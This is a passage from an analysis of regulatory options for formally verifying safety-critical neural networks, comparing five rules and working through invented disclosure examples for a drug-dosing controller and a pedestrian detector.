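| Require developers to attempt verification or justify not doing so | Makers of all safety-critical networks | No known proposal for networks; IEC 61508 works similarly for ordinary programs |
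| Accept proof as one means among several | Only makers who choose to offer a proof | Aviation regulators, and ISO/IEC committees in draft |
| Require a checkable certificate wherever a maker relies on a proof | Makers who use proofs as evidence | Researchers want certificates, but there is no known proposal for the rule |
| Regulate the words "formally verified" | Anyone who uses them to describe a product | Keles and Cullen and colleagues want precise statements, but propose no rule |

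Of the five rules, only the one that accepts proof as one means among several is an existing policy. The other four were constructed for this comparison and draw on older standards and researchers' recommendations.

### Proof for small networks at the highest risk level

Under this rule, a manufacturer would have to prove properties of a network if a failure could kill people, the network had only a few inputs with known physical ranges, and engineers could write down what it must do. The rule would cover a collision-avoidance network but not a pedestrian detector. It therefore avoids two of the main objections to a general mandate, that nobody can specify perception and that verifiers cannot handle large networks. Khlaaf and Ryan's *Verification of the learned model*, guidance from the University of York, similarly describes proof as promising for well-specified systems that engineers could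 also have written as ordinary code, but not for cameras and other perception systems.

In aviation, such a rule might widen the use of neural networks. Engineers give each aircraft function an assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. According to a presentation on SAE International and EUROCAE's draft guidelines for machine learning, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), applicants cannot use the guidelines for anything above level C. The drafters set this limit because of the uncertainties of a new technology. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives 31 December 2026 as the target date for publishing the guidelines. A later edition could allow small networks at levels A and B if their makers prove properties derived from the hazard analysis.

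A manufacturer could avoid the duty by adding inputs until the network was over the size limit, by using a camera where a few simple sensors would do, or by keeping the specification too vague to formalise. All three would be harder if the committee defined the class by the task instead of the network, so that the duty applied whenever a few measurements were enough to do the task safely.

Manufacturers could also prove something irrelevant, such as φ₃, which covers aircraft already too close to avoid each other. To prevent this, the assessor should agree on the property with the manufacturer before anyone runs the verifier.

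### An attempt or a justification

A committee could instead require every maker of a safety-critical network to try to prove at least one property linked to a hazard, or to explain in writing why it did not try. The explanation would need the assessor's approval, as IEC 61508 already requires when a team leaves out a "highly recommended" technique.

A rule that required only an attempt at verification would not keep a product off the market if the attempt failed, which answers the objection that a mandate would push manufacturers towards small, less accurate networks. The rule would still bring some of the benefits of verification, because a counterexample is useful even if the manufacturer never completes a proof. The committee could also limit the computing time. For example, 100 checks of up to an hour each would take at most about four days on one machine, although engineers would need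 more time to choose the properties.

A manufacturer could satisfy the rule with a token effort. It could run a weak verifier with a short time limit, get "unknown" every time and file the results, or it could copy a standard paragraph saying that its network is too large. A minimum computing time and a list of acceptable verifiers would prevent the first, but only a knowledgeable assessor can judge whether a network really is too large to verify.

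Attaching consequences to a verifier's "unknown" result would also help. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) proposes "residual unknown registers" for AI agents, which list what nobody has verified, tested or explained. Each entry can trigger further tests or limit how people use the system. For example, if a verifier could not settle whether a controller is safe at low temperatures, the manufacturer would have to test it in the cold or forbid its use there.

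### Proof as one means among several

In its 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, asks applicants to verify that a trained model is robust in adverse conditions. The agency calls formal methods "promising" for this, but notes that they seem limited to local evaluations. It also suggests a more modest use, in which engineers search for inputs that fool the network, add them to the training data and retrain.

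The agency comes closer to requiring proof when engineers convert or compress a network to fit an aircraft's computer. Applicants should show that the change has not harmed the network's properties, and EASA expects that they will need "specific verification methods", with formal methods as its example. Elsewhere in the paper, it also allows them to run both versions on the same test data and compare the results. If f is the original network, g the converted one and τ the largest acceptable difference, the property to prove is

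for all x in X, |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ τ.

Engineers don't need to define a pedestrian to require that a converted network be about as good as the original, so they can state this requirement even for a camera network, though a verifier may not be able to prove it for a large one. Such a proof would not show that either network is safe.

Under this approach, manufacturers can use proof where it works and other evidence elsewhere, which answers the objections about cost and displaced safety work. In EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the agency and Collins Aerospace tried formal methods on a network that estimates how long mechanical bearings will last. They found that the methods could support several of the agency's objectives, but that the tools need to handle larger networks.

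Manufacturers can also offer evidence that a narrower rule might exclude. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* argues that running a network on every grid point meets two of the agency's objectives, because it covers every requirement and shows that the checking is complete. A rule that accepted only a verifier's answer would exclude this evidence.

The approach is weak because a manufacturer can pick the most flattering evidence for each claim and present the collection as if it covered everything. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against combining evidence without checking whether the pieces share causes of failure or apply to different conditions. A proof might cover small brightness changes to 1,000 photographs, and road tests might cover dry days. Even together, they would not show how the vehicle performs on a wet night. Like DO-333 for conventional aircraft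 software, the approach also creates less demand for better verifiers than a mandate would.

### A certificate wherever a maker relies on a proof

One possible rule would not require manufacturers to supply proofs. But a manufacturer that used a proof to justify omitting other evidence, such as some of its tests, would have to supply a proof certificate that a separate program can check. This separate check answers the objection that verifiers contain bugs.

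Dykstra argues that AI can help produce formal evidence, but that others must be able to inspect it independently. He warns that using two AI models with the same prompts, tools and data gives little independence. For the same reason, a manufacturer should not supply both the certificate and the only program that can read it.

Most verifiers do not yet produce certificates, so the rule would exclude them if it took effect immediately. During a transition, the committee could accept matching answers from two verifiers that share no important code, if both had passed tests with hidden counterexamples.

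A manufacturer might call its proof "supporting information" to avoid having to supply a certificate, while dropping the tests that the proof was meant to replace. The assessor can check for this by reviewing the file without the proof. If a safety claim then lacks enough support, the manufacturer was relying on the proof and must supply a certificate.

### A rule about the label

Another option is to regulate only what sellers claim. Anyone could sell an unverified network, but a seller who called a product "formally verified" would have to state the property, input set, model version, tool and assumptions alongside the claim. Cullen and colleagues want developers to present robustness certificates as "constrained assurances" tied to particular attacks, sizes of change and data, and a labelling rule would make this mandatory.

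The rule addresses the objection about false assurance and requires little extra work, since a manufacturer that has completed a proof already knows these facts. It would also have given the buyers of VIPER something specific to check. However, it makes products safer only if buyers or assessors act on what they read.

Sellers could switch to phrases such as "mathematically assured", or hide one weak property in a list of forty. The rule should therefore cover any claim of proof, whatever the wording, and require a short, plain statement of the main hazards that the proof does not address.

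### Where a proof fits in an assurance case

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies of assurance cases, also called safety cases, and developed templates for AI. They judge formal evidence by these criteria:

- The proof is sound.
- The tool is qualified, meaning that someone has shown it to be reliable enough for this use.
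- The verified model corresponds to the system that actually runs.
- Readers can trace the assumptions, and the proofs cover the critical properties.

A proof supports a deductive argument, in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Lee and colleagues point out that such arguments need stable premises and are rarely enough for behaviour that emerges from training. They also found that many published safety cases do not specify how independent, recent or complete the evidence must be, and that at most a tenth of the studies link safety claims to monitoring after release.

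Take a product based on the vancomycin network that Sirman and colleagues verified, with the invented drug values used earlier. Its main claim might be: "Version 2.1 keeps the concentration at or below 20 milligrams per litre in adults who weigh 50 to 100 kilograms." The manufacturer has to support several smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No single dose takes the concentration above the limit in the patient model | Proof about the network | Complete |
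| If every dose meets this condition, repeated doses stay within the limit | Mathematical proof | Complete |
| The patient model does not underestimate the effect of a dose | Clinical measurements | Still owed |
| Blood tests read at most 1 milligram per litre too low | Laboratory records | Still owed |
| The device runs the network that the verifier analysed | Comparison of files, arithmetic and hardware | Still owed |
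| The doses are large enough to treat the infection | Clinical trial | Still owed |

The missing evidence can matter as much as the proof. Suppose the concentration is 12 and the network orders the largest dose that the property allows. In the model, the drug spreads through 50 litres of the patient's body, so the dose adds 8 and the concentration reaches 20. If the drug spreads through only 40 litres in a real patient, the same dose adds 10 and the concentration reaches 22. The proof is still valid, but its assumption of 50 litres is false for this patient.

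Measurement errors have a similar effect. If the true concentration is 13 but the blood test shows 12, a dose that adds 8 raises the true concentration to 21. Engineers can allow for this by proving the property with a limit of 19 and withholding the dose whenever the reading is above 19.

Engineers can also automate part of the paperwork. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) describes a method that turns a written requirement into a formal statement, checks it against a model of a robot's software and enters the result in the assurance case. The method is not for neural networks, but a similar link between requirement and result would help engineers see which claims lose support when a proof fails.

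### A model clause and two disclosure statements

The following clause is an invented example that combines parts of several rules. It would apply to networks whose failure could cause death or serious injury:

1. The manufacturer shall derive a property from the hazard analysis and attempt to prove it, or justify to the assessor why it has not done so.
2. For each property, the manufacturer shall state the hazard, the inputs covered, the network version, the arithmetic and hardware, the verifier and its version, every answer obtained, the assumptions, and the main hazards not covered.
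3. If the manufacturer omits other evidence because of a proof, it shall supply a certificate that an independent program can check.
4. If anything in the statement changes, the manufacturer shall repeat the proof or show that it still applies.
5. The manufacturer shall not claim that a product is formally verified without publishing the statement beside the claim.

Point 4 matters even if nobody retrains the model. When an applicant moves an approved model to a new computer, EASA expects the applicant to meet the implementation objectives again, because the new hardware and software may change the model's behaviour.

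The table gives invented examples of what manufacturers might disclose about the dosing controller and a camera-based pedestrian detector. In the dosing model, each milligram of the drug raises its concentration by at most 0.0155 milligrams per litre, not 1/50 = 0.02, because the body absorbs the drug gradually and eliminates some of it before the concentration peaks.

| | Dosing controller | Pedestrian detector |
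|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Too much of the drug damages the kidneys | The car hits someone it failed to detect |
| Property | The reading plus 0.0155 times the dose in milligrams is never above 19 | The network still reports the pedestrian if each pixel's brightness changes by up to 2% |
| Inputs covered | Readings of 0 to 19 milligrams per litre; temperatures of 35 to 41 °C; white cell counts of 1 to 30 billion per litre; ages 18 to 90; weights of 50 to 100 kilograms | Small changes to 1,000 listed photographs |
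| Network and computer | Version 2.1, 32-bit arithmetic, chip Q | Version 7.4, 8-bit arithmetic, chip R |
| Verifier and answers | Verifier A 3.1: proved | Verifier A 3.1: 610 proved, 90 violated, 300 unknown |
| Assumptions | Each milligram adds at most 0.0155 milligrams per litre at the peak; blood tests read at most 1 too low; doses are 12 hours apart | The photographs represent what the camera will see |
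| Main hazards not covered | Doses too small to treat the infection; wrong patient data | Pedestrians in all other scenes; braking for people who aren't there |

A hospital can use the dosing statement. A pharmacist can see that the statement excludes children, ask for evidence that a milligram never adds more than 0.0155 at the peak, and check how accurate the hospital's blood tests are. The property is also clearly connected to the hazard, so the assessor knows what further evidence to request.

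For the pedestrian detector, the clause stops being useful at point 1, because nobody can state mathematically that the network must report every pedestrian. Every manufacturer could submit the same justification, so the assessor would learn nothing about a particular product. If the manufacturer offers local robustness instead, the statement will be accurate but have little connection to the hazard. At 30 images per second, a camera takes 1,000 images in about 33 seconds. Khlaaf and Ryan object that nobody can predict all the inputs a network will meet, and that it is unclear which safety claim local robustness would support.

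A better choice of property would help a little. Grese and Pasareanu's *Verification of the learned model*, another part of the York guidance, describes *targeted robustness*, which rules out one particular wrong answer. A manufacturer could prove that small changes to an image never make the network mistake a pedestrian for an empty road. The network might still answer "cyclist", but the car would brake for a cyclist too. However, the proof would still cover only the listed photographs and small variations of them.

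The other points still have some value. Point 2 would reveal the 90 violations, point 4 would prevent the manufacturer from using old results for a new version, and point 5 would stop it from advertising the detector simply as "formally verified". Point 3 would rarely apply, since these proofs could not justify skipping road tests.

Grese and Pasareanu also suggest using verified regions as guards while a network is running. For the dosing controller, a few lines of code can compare the five inputs with the ranges in the statement and call a nurse if any input is out of range. A similar guard for the pedestrian detector would reject almost every image, because hardly any new street scene matches one of the 1,000 photographs to within 2% at every pixel.
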